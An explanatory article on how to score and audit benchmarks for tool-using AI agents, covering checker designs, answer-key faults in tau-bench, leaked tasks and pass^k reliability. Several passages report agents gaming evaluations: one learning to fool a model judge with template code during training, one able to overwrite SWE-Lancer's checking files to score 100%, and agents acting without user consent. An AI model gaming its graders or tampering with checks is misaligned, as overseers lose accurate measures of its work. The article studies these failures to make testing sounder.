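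If the results are meant to apply to real users, some runs need real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulation for the broad comparison, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. On a campus, students could bring their own errands instead of acting out a script. They would be less likely to misread the request, but the tester would have to work out the correct result for each errand.

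## Deciding whether a run succeeded

Two reasonable checkers can give different results for the same run. For example, if an agent books the wrong room, cancels it and then books the right one, some checkers pass the run and others fail it.

The examples below use a version of the room puzzle in which room E at 15:00 is the only booking that fits. The agent has to propose the room to the student, wait for a yes, make the booking and email the advisor. The answer key contains the booking and an email that reads "The meeting is in room E at 15:00".

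### Comparing the final state

The simplest approach is to ignore how the agent got there and compare the world it left behind with the correct one. τ-bench works this way. Its answer key lists the correct write actions, so a program can apply them to a fresh copy of the database to find out how it should look at the end. Yao and colleagues then compute a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The reward is the product of two terms, each either 0 or 1, so a run succeeds only if both are 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every fact that the answer key requires.

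For Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, the refund must go to the right credit card, and the agent's messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts she could save. The agent can look up anything and phrase its messages freely. Any sequence of actions that produces the correct database earns the reward, so Lu and colleagues seem wrong to describe τ-bench as requiring one predetermined sequence.

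Comparing whole databases catches many side effects without extra work. If the agent also changes Mei's address, the databases differ and the run fails. The comparison can also detect some mistakes the agent has corrected. In τ-bench's airline, a cancelled reservation stays in the database with the status "cancelled", so an agent that books the wrong flight and then cancels it leaves a record that isn't in the answer key.

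The check on required facts is much looser, because it only looks for the numbers as text. An agent that swaps the two amounts misinforms Mei but still passes if it makes the right return. However, an agent that tells her she would save "about $54" fails.

Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but the final database looks the same whether or not the agent asked. The researchers defend the reward rule as fast, faithful and already hard enough for the models they tested, the best of which completed about 61% of the shop tasks. That last reason weakens as agents improve, because a larger share of their remaining faults will be ones the database can't show.

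In MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues vary this method by taking a snapshot of the world before and after the run and comparing the differences with a list of expected changes. This key is easier to read, since it might contain only one new booking and one new email. To catch side effects, the program also has to fail a run for changes that aren't on the list.

### Milestones and minefields

A final-state check gives a score of zero both to an agent that nearly finished and to one that did nothing. ToolSandbox (Lu et al.) scores events during the run to measure how far each agent got. It checks for milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not.

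The task of sending a text message with cellular service turned off has four milestones. The agent must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and then call the message tool with the right arguments. Finally, the phone's message database must contain a message to the right number with roughly the right text. These ordering rules form a graph with arrows from earlier events to later ones and no loops, so the agent can choose the order where it doesn't matter.

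A program compares each milestone with the state of the world and the tool calls at each turn, and gives each comparison a similarity from 0 to 1. It then looks for the best way to match milestones to turns without breaking the ordering rules. With m milestones, the score is:

score₊ = the highest possible value of (sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₘ) / m

score = score₊ if no minefield has a similarity above 0, and 0 otherwise

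The room task could have three milestones: reading the advisor's calendar, booking room E at 15:00, and emailing the advisor. Suppose the agent does all three but words the email as "I booked room E for us at 15:00". The recipient must match exactly, and it does, so it scores 1. For the text, ToolSandbox can use a measure called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Here that series is "room E at 15:00", which has four words. The expected email and the agent's email each have eight words, so the similarity is 2 × 4 / (8 + 8) = 0.5.

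ToolSandbox takes the geometric mean of the similarity scores for a record's fields, so the email's similarity is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.7. The three milestones score 1, 1 and 0.7, for an average of 0.9. If the tester has marked cancelling another person's booking as a minefield and the agent also does this, the score is 0.

Because the score is a geometric mean, an email whose recipient scores 0 gets 0 overall, even if its text is perfect. But word overlap is a poor measure of whether the text is right. An email that gives the wrong time, "The meeting is in room E at 16:00", shares seven of its eight words with the key, and the run would score 0.98. That is higher than the score of the agent that gave the right time in its own words. A tester using this measure should check times, places and amounts separately and exactly.

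Partial credit also makes the scores easy to misread. GPT-4o's average of 73.0 in ToolSandbox includes credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the percentage of tasks completed. In one run, GPT-4o earned credit for turning on the services it needed and requesting the current location, even though it ran out of turns before finishing. Partial credit helps testers see where agents get stuck, but they should also report the share of runs that fully met every milestone, to show how often the user got what they wanted.

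Minefields mostly appear in tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent has no tool for getting the current time, so any call to the function that calculates the difference between two times must contain an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored 0. The rule also rewards agents that hardly use tools. The small model Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on these tasks and GPT-4o scored 42.0, but Mistral scored only 9.5 on tasks that needed several tool calls. Lu and colleagues call Mistral's high score a side effect of its weakness.

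Some milestones refer to earlier ones. One type can require that a particular database stay unchanged between two events, which catches an agent that edits the calendar when it should only be searching for a room. Another requires a later call to use the output of an earlier one, so the tester can see whether the agent used the phone number it looked up.

These checks take a lot of work to write. Lu and colleagues had one person write the milestones and another attempt the tasks in the agent's role, then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. They say this effort is the main obstacle to making the test larger.

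*DynSTEER* tries to automate the choice of milestones. A language model drafts several plans from the request, the tools and the starting state, without seeing the answer key. A program discards plans that name nonexistent tools or contain circular orderings, then keeps each milestone that appears in more than half of the remaining plans. This should keep one unusual plan from determining the milestones. But the same model writes all the plans, so if it always includes emailing the advisor before booking, that step will become a milestone even if the task doesn't require it.

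### Checking every write action

Gaia2's checker compares the agent's write actions with a stored set of correct ones. Froger and colleagues leave read actions out, because many different searches can lead to the same correct booking. A message to the user counts as a write action, so the checker also covers what the agent reports. It works in this order:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must equal those in the key, or the run fails at once.
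2. It goes through the correct actions in an order that respects their dependencies and looks for a matching action by the agent. Values such as an email's ID must match exactly. For free text, a language model reads the request and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent, using guidelines for that tool. The email guidelines, for example, cover signatures.
3. For each match, it confirms that the agent had already done everything the action depends on. If two emails both depend on a booking, the agent can send them in either order, but only after booking.
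4. If the key specifies a delay, it checks the timing. The agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so a message due after three minutes can go out between 2:55 and 3:25.
5. The run succeeds only if every correct action has a match.

In tasks with several turns, the checker runs at the end of each turn, and the next turn normally begins only if the agent has passed the current one. This avoids continuing a run that has already failed.

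*ARE*, which describes the platform under Gaia2, gives the main argument for comparing each write action instead of the final state, which is that an agent that adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects it may leave the same calendar as one that gets it right the first time. Comparing each action distinguishes the two, which matters when some mistakes do harm before the agent can fix them. However, the checker also rejects harmless variations, such as creating an event and then editing its title when the answer key does both in one call.

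Froger and colleagues tested the checker on 450 hand-labelled runs. For comparison, they had the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge each run from a single prompt containing all of the agent's actions and all of the criteria.

| Measure | Meaning | Gaia2's checker | Model judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of all runs where the verdict matched the human label | 0.98 | 0.72 |
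| Precision | Share of the runs it passed that people had also passed | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Recall | Share of the runs people had passed that it also passed | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The model judge and Gaia2's checker differ most in precision. When the model judge passed a run, it was right only slightly more than half the time. The three figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were real successes. The model judge would have passed about 116 of those and about 103 failures, overstating the success rate as 49% when it was really 31%. Gaia2's checker would have passed about 133 successes and one failure, for a success rate of 30%.

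Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from giving it a smaller task. Code handled the counting, order and identifiers, and the model only compared pieces of text. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 made little difference. Agreement was 0.96 with either, though recall fell to 0.89, perhaps because Froger and colleagues had written the prompts for Llama. All three models are now old, and a current one would probably do better as the only judge.

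The 98% shows only that the checker applies its rules accurately. People labelled each run with the verdict that the checker was supposed to give, so they marked a run as failed if it sent the right message through the wrong app. A phone's owner might not agree with 98% of the verdicts.

### Queries written for one task

A tester can also write a short program for each task that looks for the correct result. In Hugging Face's calendar server, these are database queries. For the room task, one query might be:

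```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bookings
WHERE booked_by = 'student' AND room = 'E'
  AND day = 'Week 3, Tuesday' AND start_time = '15:00'
  AND status = 'active';
```

The query should return 1, but it also returns 1 if the agent has booked room C as well, because it counts only bookings for room E. A second query that counts all the student's active bookings that day would catch the extra one. Queries are quick to write and easy to read. Because they check only what their author specified, they don't reject a run over a harmless difference elsewhere in the database, but they also miss any side effect the author didn't think of.

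A sample script in *ARE* shows how easily a check can miss part of a request. The user asks for a meeting at 10:00 the next day with a named person, and an email to that person with the subject "intro meeting". The script checks the email's recipient but not its subject, so any subject would pass. It does sensibly accept either the person's name or their email address in the attendee list, where a single stored answer might have allowed only one. *ARE* also warns that such scripts must handle cases like two contacts with the same name.

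Hugging Face's configuration file also lists the tools the agent should use, but the list is only for tracking. This is a good way to treat expected tools, because an agent that already has the advisor's address from earlier in the conversation doesn't need to look it up.

### Matching text word for word

StuLife requires emails to match the expected text word for word, which is the strictest check in any of these environments. Cai and colleagues use it to test whether an agent can extract information from a request and put it in the right fields. The check takes almost no resources to run, and two testers will always get the same result.

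The rule suits the recipient, since an address with one wrong letter goes to somebody else. It suits the body only when the request dictates the text. If the student says "let my advisor know where we're meeting", an exact match rejects every one of these emails:

- "The meeting is in room E at 15:00." (with a full stop that the key doesn't have)
- "The meeting is in room E at 3 pm"
- "Hello Professor, the meeting is in room E at 15:00"

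Requiring an exact match on an email's body measures whether the agent can copy text. This skill matters, because an agent that rewrites a message it was told to send unchanged has made a mistake. But a low score on tasks scored this way isn't evidence that the agent writes bad emails.

### Model judges with rubrics

A language model can recognise that "3 pm" and "15:00" mean the same thing. It can also assess things that leave no trace in the database, such as whether the agent explained a refusal honestly. The tester gives it a rubric, which is a list of criteria to apply to the transcript. A rubric for the room task might contain these questions:

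- Did the student agree to this room and time before the agent booked it?
- Does the email to the advisor give the correct room and time?
- Does everything the agent told the student match the tool results?

Questions like these are safer than "Did the agent complete the task?" because each one points the judge to a specific part of the transcript. The judge also needs to see the tool calls and their results, or it can't tell a real booking from a false claim of one.

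Ma and colleagues combine their comparison of snapshots with two model judges, one for the agent and one for the simulated user. The second judge helps identify runs that failed because the user behaved incoherently.

*DynSTEER* first uses a program without a language model to check things like error codes and the format of tool calls. If a stage of the run scores poorly or the result is uncertain, a language model reviews later stages, and the weakest aspects get a separate review. The paper reports that this improves "discriminability" on ToolSandbox by 85% compared with judging whole transcripts, from 0.027 to 0.050, meaning that the scores distinguished four models more clearly. The verdicts weren't necessarily more accurate, because errors that affect some models more than others can also spread the scores out. The system also stops runs that seem beyond saving, which reduced the number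 of steps by about 18% but could end runs in which the agent would have recovered.

Agents can also learn to fool a model judge. When Froger and colleagues used Gaia2's checker to reward an agent during training, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex template code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent sent a long string of nested "if" conditions that never named anybody, and the judge accepted it. Adding a general check on the style of the messages stopped this. The agent learned the trick because training rewarded it, so the risk is greatest when the same judge is used for both training and testing. Reading some of the runs that the judge passed is worthwhile even in an ordinary test.

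### Five transcripts, six checkers

The differences are easier to see on the same runs. In all five transcripts, the agent reads the advisor's calendar and ends by telling the student that room E is booked for 15:00.

- In the correct run, it proposes room E, gets a yes, makes the booking and sends the advisor the email in the key.
- In the corrected run, it also gets a yes, but books room C by mistake. It notices that C has no screen, cancels it and books room E.
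- In the reworded run, everything is correct, but the email reads "I booked room E for us at 15:00".
- In the empty run, it proposes the room, gets a yes and says "Done", but never makes the booking or sends the email.
- In the unapproved run, it books room E and emails the advisor without asking the student first.

The final-state check in this example covers the active bookings, the email recipients, and whether the agent's messages contain "room E" and "15:00". The milestones are the three from the worked case, and there are no minefields. The write-action key includes the question to the student, which must come before the booking.

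| Checker | Correct | Corrected | Reworded | Empty | Unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state and required facts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Milestones | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Every write action | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Queries for this task | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Exact match on the email | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Model judge with the rubric above | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

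(The last row assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and can see the tool calls.)

The empty run fails every pass-or-fail check but earns a third of the milestone score for reading the calendar. Four of the six checkers give the unapproved run full marks. In principle, a tester could catch the unapproved run by adding a milestone for asking the student.

Whether the corrected run should pass depends on the service. Holding a study room for ten seconds harms nobody, and the agent deserves credit for noticing its mistake. If the agent had booked a non-refundable flight, cancelling it wouldn't undo the damage. The final-state check would also fail the corrected run if it included cancelled bookings, as τ-bench's does, so the verdict may depend on how the database stores cancellations. It is better for the tester to decide in advance whether such runs should pass.

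### Combining checkers and catching side effects

For scheduling and booking tasks, the test should normally use the environment's final state to decide whether the agent achieved the result. Code can check that state exactly, and the check doesn't depend on the agent's route or its description of what it did. Other checks can cover what the state doesn't show.

Checking consent means checking that the student agreed before the agent booked the room. A program can find the booking call in the transcript, look at the last messages before it, and fail the run if the student hasn't replied to a proposal. A model judge then only has to decide whether the reply agreed to that room and time. For emails, code can check the recipient and look for the correct room, while a judge decides whether the whole text is accurate.

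Adding checks makes it more likely that a good run will fail. If a run must pass four checks, and each independently rejects 2% of good runs, about 8% of good runs will fail (1 − 0.98⁴). The tester should therefore store the result of each check as well as the overall verdict, so that they can trace a sudden rise in failures to the check responsible.

Side effects need a broader search, because nobody can list all the things an agent might do by mistake. This procedure should catch most of them:

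1. Save the entire world state before the run and compare it with the state at the end, including parts that the task has nothing to do with.
2. Remove the changes that the task calls for, and harmless ones such as an email being marked as read.
3. Remove changes that the world made by itself. In Gaia2, new emails arrive during the run, and the platform's log records whether each event came from the agent, the user or the environment.
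4. Treat whatever is left as a side effect.
5. Search the log for write actions that the agent later reversed, since these may not appear in the comparison.
6. Search the read actions too if the world contains private information, because opening a confidential file changes nothing.

Minefields are worth adding for the few actions that should always mean failure, such as deleting somebody else's appointment. They should use exact conditions, because any similarity above zero reduces the whole score to zero. If a minefield relied on word overlap, a run could fail for sending a harmless email that shared the word "the" with a forbidden one.

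Reporting side effects separately is usually better than deducting them from a combined score. For example, StuLife's overall score, StuGPA, gives 50 of its 100 points for exam accuracy, 30 for attending classes, 8 for tasks set by the advisor, 6 for club activities and 6 for personal responsibility, which an agent can lose through unused bookings and missed meetings. Walking around campus, choosing courses and using the library earn no points directly, although they make up about a third of the tasks. GPT-5 has the highest StuGPA of any model tested, with 17.90 to Grok 4's 17.38, but Grok 4 completed more of the tasks, 15.2% compared with 12.4%. A reader can't tell from either number how many library seats the agents booked and left empty, and someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a real booking system would want that count reported separately.

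## Finding faults in the test before trusting its scores

A checker can apply its rules exactly and still give the wrong verdict if the answer key is wrong. The best-documented case is the airline half of τ-bench. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) report an audit of the whole test, done at Amazon, and list corrections to 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Model developers had been reporting scores on those tasks for more than a year.

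Researchers at Princeton, who run a public ranking called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, now leave the 24 tasks out of their main results. Their results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes the faults. Some answer keys contain errors, such as the wrong passenger details, and others contradict the airline's policy. Some requests are ambiguous, and some can't be fulfilled because they involve dates that have already passed.

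A tester can find most such faults before publishing a score. The checks below are in the order it makes sense to run them.

### Replaying the answer key

The first check uses a scripted agent that makes the calls in the answer key, tells the user any required facts and stops. This agent should pass every task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an automatic solver of this kind in a checklist written after studying 17 tests of agents.

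This check is easy to get wrong in τ-bench. The benchmark creates the correct database by running the answer key, so replaying the key compares its result with itself, and the two match even if an action fails. Suppose the key charges a gift card that the customer doesn't have. The tool rejects the call and leaves the database unchanged, so the unchanged database becomes the "correct" outcome. An agent that completes the purchase with a valid card then fails the test.

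The tester should therefore treat any error during the replay as a fault in the task. According to the Systems Analysis wiki's article on τ-bench, Sierra later fixed several problems, including missing payment methods. The tester should also check the replay code. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) credits a contributor to τ²-bench with proposing a fix for its "lenient replay".

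It also helps to replay copies of the answer key with deliberate errors. In the room puzzle, one copy could book room E at 14:30 instead of 15:00, and another could leave out the email to the advisor. If either passes, the checker is too loose.

If the environment depends on anything outside the testers' control, they have to repeat the replay before each evaluation. OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, used live websites for some tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

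### A correct refusal that scored zero

A key can replay without errors and still break the policy. One of the tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected goes wrong like this:

1. A customer, Ethan Martin, complains about a delayed flight.
2. The agent looks up his profile and his reservation.
3. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. He doesn't want to do either, so the agent declines to compensate him and changes nothing.
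4. The checker applies the key to a fresh database. The key contains one write action, which sends him a certificate for $150.
5. The two databases differ by that certificate, so the run scores 0.

An agent that ignores the policy and sends the $150 certificate scores 1. Replaying the answer key doesn't expose the fault because the certificate tool doesn't enforce the rule, so somebody has to compare the key with the policy.

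The corrected key contains only the two lookups, so the final database should match the starting one. This creates a different weakness, which the next check measures.

### Agents that do nothing and agents that guess

Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. A working agent based on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, uses all 50 airline tasks, and 13 of its 26 results are below 38%.

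The empty agent passes the tasks where it should refuse the request, because the checker can't distinguish an agent that read the policy and explained it from one that crashed. The 13 lower-scoring agents may still have completed bookings that the empty agent couldn't, but their overall scores are weak evidence of whether they can handle an airline booking.

Correcting the answer keys might not lower the 38%. In Cuadron and colleagues' list, four tasks that originally required a change, including Ethan Martin's, now require none. Four others now require a change but originally didn't. In one of these, the customer wants to move a trip to later dates, but the original key contained no actions. Publishing the do-nothing score for the 26 clean tasks beside the agents' scores would be useful.

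Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that recites the entire database to the customer, which at a real airline would disclose every passenger's details. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The extra passes came from tasks where the checker searches the agent's messages for a piece of text from the database.

Model judges can make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a test of agents on websites, accepted an empty reply for tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

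An agent that acts at random tests for a different fault, a task with so few possible outcomes that guessing works. The agent should make valid calls with arguments from the simulated world, because random text would only produce errors. In the room puzzle, the booking system would accept 13 of the 15 combinations of room and time, and only one is correct, so a random agent that makes one booking succeeds about 8% of the time. If the task offered only two free slots, it would succeed 50% of the time.

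When an agent can score well by doing nothing, the simplest solution is to report separate success rates for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't. An agent that refuses everything then scores 0% on the first group.

### People in the agent's place

Next, people should attempt the tasks with the same policy, tools and requests as the agent. If a careful person's result differs from the answer key, either could be wrong, but the tester knows which task to check.

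Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer may ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the answer key accepts only one.

Some airline requests were clear but had more than one good outcome. One customer wanted the second-cheapest flights, and two pairs of flights qualified. Another customer could have had either no checked bags or three free ones. The original answer key listed only one outcome for each task, though two people working separately might well have chosen different ones.

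If each attempt takes 15 minutes, two people could each try all 50 airline tasks in a combined 25 hours. That is little work for a test that developers use to compare their models.

The corrections also need a second reviewer. In one task, a customer says somebody approved a cancellation by phone. In the original answer key, the agent only looks up the booking, while in the corrected key it cancels the booking. But any customer could claim to have approval. Unless the booking was eligible for cancellation anyway, the original key looks safer.

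Another correction removes some searches and a calculation from a key but keeps the same write action. That edit can't change a verdict, because τ-bench compares only the final databases. So slightly fewer than 24 airline keys may have given wrong verdicts, although some of these tasks may also have had unclear instructions.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults capped airline scores at about 70%. The 26 clean tasks alone would allow only 52%, but agents can still pass some faulty tasks if they happen to choose the one acceptable answer in the key or make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

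### Tasks that every agent fails

After several agents have run, the tester should read every task that none of them passed. Hard and impossible tasks both score zero, and only the transcripts show the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest being most suspicious when agents consistently fail tasks that look easy.

Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, shows how much a check for faults can find. The notes for version 2.1 report changes to 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). After the changes, every task had been solved by at least one agent, including several that none had solved before. The largest gains came from tasks that had been affected by unclear specifications, insufficient computing resources or changes in outside software.

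The agents should use more than one program as well as more than one model. o4-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 56% on the 50 airline tasks with a simple tool-calling program, but 18% with the general-purpose program in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). A tester who had used only the general-purpose program could easily have blamed the tasks for the program's failures.

Tasks that only the strongest agents fail are also worth reading. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 lost marks on τ²-bench's airline tasks for helping customers it was supposed to refuse. They wanted to change basic-economy flights, which the policy forbids. But the policy does allow customers to move to a higher cabin, where tickets can be changed, so the model offered to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight.

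Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, quoted on the blog dave-engineer (2025), but called it a loophole in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model also treated cancelling and rebooking as different from modifying a booking. Both routes lowered its score because the grading counted only an outright refusal as correct.

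The answer key seems more at fault than the model here. In the airline example in τ-bench's own paper, the agent offers to cancel and rebook, and in one of the corrected tasks in *SABER*, the agent is supposed to upgrade a basic-economy ticket before changing the flight. An airline might still want to block these workarounds, but then its policy should forbid them. When Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using the workarounds.

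Gaps in answer keys written in advance mattered less when agents struggled to find even one solution. As agents get better at finding other permitted solutions, a key that nobody updates will reject more good runs.

### Passes that the agent did not earn

Testers have a reason to investigate failures, especially if they built the agent. Faults in the test that raise the score get less attention, so the last check is to read a random sample of the runs that passed.

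A small sample can reveal a common problem. If a share f of passes are undeserved, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 10%, reading 30 passes gives a 96% chance of seeing an undeserved one. It is better to take them from 30 different tasks, because a faulty answer key will affect every run of the same task.

The reader should check that the agent had permission for each write action, followed the policy and told the user the truth. A run that sent Ethan Martin $150 would be easy to spot this way and would lead the tester to the faulty key.

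A task that every agent passes is also worth checking. While improving CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always succeeded at one kind of attack. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting it themselves. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

### How the scores changed

The table compares the average results of the 13 agents on Princeton's page for the clean tasks with the average results on its page for the full set, *τ-bench (airline, original)*. All measures except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

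| Measure | What it covers | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of runs that passed | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence fits its results | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faults and rewording | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | How rarely and how mildly the agent breaks rules | 0.89 | 0.92 |

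If both pages cover the same runs, these figures imply that agents passed only about 25% of their attempts at the 24 faulty tasks. The highest accuracy for any agent was 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains the rise in predictability by noting that an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as failed. This explanation is probably right, but the agents didn't become much better at recognising their own failures. One part of the predictability measurement is the chance that an agent was more confident in a successful run than in a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.55 on the full set of tasks and 0.56 on the clean set. The agents seem to have been confident on nearly every task, and their confidence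 was more often justified on the clean ones.

Consistency hardly changed on average because a wrong answer key can make an agent fail every time, which counts as consistent. A tester who looked only at consistency would not have noticed that almost half the tasks had faults.

Removing the 24 faulty tasks doesn't give a perfect comparison, since they may also have been harder than the rest. The safety score also rose slightly, which may be a sign of this. A model assigns that score by reading the transcripts for broken rules, so a wrong answer key shouldn't affect it directly. The clean set is also small, with each task worth almost four percentage points.

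Cuadron and colleagues instead corrected the tasks and kept all of them. These are their results without the safeguards that the rest of their paper proposes, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

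On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last to first after the corrections. The three models' original scores spanned only six points, or three tasks, so that ranking was weak evidence. The corrected scores span 20 points. GPT-5 may have gained so much because it followed the policy more strictly than the other models and so lost more marks where the answer key violated the policy. Part of the gain for all three models may also come from clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer.

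Sierra put many of these corrections into τ³-bench, which Barres and the other maintainers released on 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's announcement, many of the revisions came from Amazon's audit and others came from users, including Anthropic. Sierra's *τ-Bench* project page reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, shop and banking tasks. The Systems Analysis wiki, summarising a separate note from Sierra, reports corrections to 27 airline tasks and 26 shop tasks. The counts could differ because the project page includes banking fixes, or because some tasks needed several fixes.

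According to the same summary, airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points on the models that Sierra reran. Changes in shop scores ranged from a small fall to a rise of 5.5 points. An airline score from before March 2026 therefore can't be compared with a later one unless both used the same version of the tasks. Some of the fixes also closed loopholes that let an agent reach the right result by an unintended route, so an agent could lose marks it had earned before.

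### Leaked answers and fresh tasks

Even a correct answer key is useless if the agent has seen it. On 8 December 2025, Princeton withdrew all the results of one agent program from its τ-bench airline leaderboard. The program, a "few-shot" agent, gave the model some worked examples before each task, and its file of examples contained tasks from the test.

A model could benefit without doing anything dishonest, because the program gave it the examples. Before a run, a tester can search everything the agent will receive for the names, booking numbers and sentences that appear in the test. Agents that can open files need stricter separation from the test material. SWE-Lancer, a programming test, kept its checking code in a password-protected archive on the same computer as the agent. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the files in the archive without knowing the password and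 score 100% without doing any of the work.

Leaks into training data are harder to detect. τ-bench's tasks, keys, policies and old transcripts are public, and developers train models on text from the internet. Princeton encrypts its downloadable transcripts, which should make them less likely to end up in training data. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

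Faulty answer keys can help expose memorisation. In one τ-bench shop task, the original key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, which the policy forbids. An agent that normally follows the policy would be unlikely to do this without having seen the key, so if it passes such a task, the tester should suspect memorisation.

A more systematic method is to alter a detail that changes the answer. In the room puzzle, the tester could swap the calendars of rooms D and E so that only D works. An agent that still books E may be repeating a remembered answer. Testers can use code to generate hundreds of such variants, each with its own rooms, bookings and answer key, and compare scores on the public and new versions. If the two sets are equally difficult, a large drop on the new one suggests leakage. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend generating tasks from adjustable templates,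 partly to stop agents from looking up answers online.

New tasks are more likely to contain mistakes than ones that many people have used, so they need all the same checks. Keeping them hidden also makes it harder for outsiders to find those mistakes. Amazon's researchers could audit τ-bench, and Anthropic could submit corrections, only because Sierra had made the tasks public. A reasonable compromise is to keep the current tasks hidden, let an outside group inspect them under an agreement not to share them, and publish each set when a new one replaces it.

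## Running each task many times to measure reliability

Even with sound tasks and correct answer keys, an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, because the model and the simulated user may both choose different words or actions. With only one run per task, testers can't tell whether an agent that scores 75% always passes the same three quarters of the tasks or has a 75% chance of passing each one. They can tell by running each task several times from the same starting state.

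### Scoring a group of runs

Testers summarize repeated runs with pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. Pass@k is older and comes from tests of code-writing models, where a program can try several answers and keep one that works.

A tester can estimate both from n runs of each task, as long as n is at least k. Suppose c of the n runs succeed. There are C(n,k) ways to pick a group of k runs out of n. Of these groups, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n − c,k) contain only failures. Every other group has at least one of each. Averaging over the tasks gives:

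pass^k = average of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − average of C(n − c,k) / C(n,k)

For example, if an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 70 possible groups of four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes. Pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or 0.21. Every group of four includes at least one success because only two runs failed, so pass@4 is 1.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average when there are few runs. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so its true chance of passing twice in a row is 25%. A tester who does two runs and squares the success rate will get 100% a quarter of the time, 25% half the time and 0% otherwise, which averages 37.5%. The formula above gives 100% when both runs succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages the correct 25%.

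### Two agents that both score 75%

Suppose a tester runs two agents eight times on every task. The steady agent solves the same three quarters of the tasks in every run and never solves the rest. The erratic agent solves every task in six of the eight runs.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.25 |

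Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time at every task.

(Six successes on every single task is tidier than chance would produce. If each run independently had a 75% chance of success, some tasks would get eight successes and others four, and pass^4 would average 0.75⁴, or 0.32.)

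For unattended work, such as managing a calendar while its owner is on holiday, an agent that consistently fails the same tasks is better than one that fails unpredictably. After a few weeks, the owner knows which tasks the consistent agent can't do and stops delegating them. Its developers can also reproduce its failures, which makes them easier to fix. The unpredictable agent might book the right room on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday, so somebody has to check everything it does.

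The erratic agent is better when checking is easy and a failed attempt does no harm. For example, a traveller who wants a route with at most one change of train can ask for four routes and pick one that works. The erratic agent can also sometimes complete errands that the steady agent never does. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

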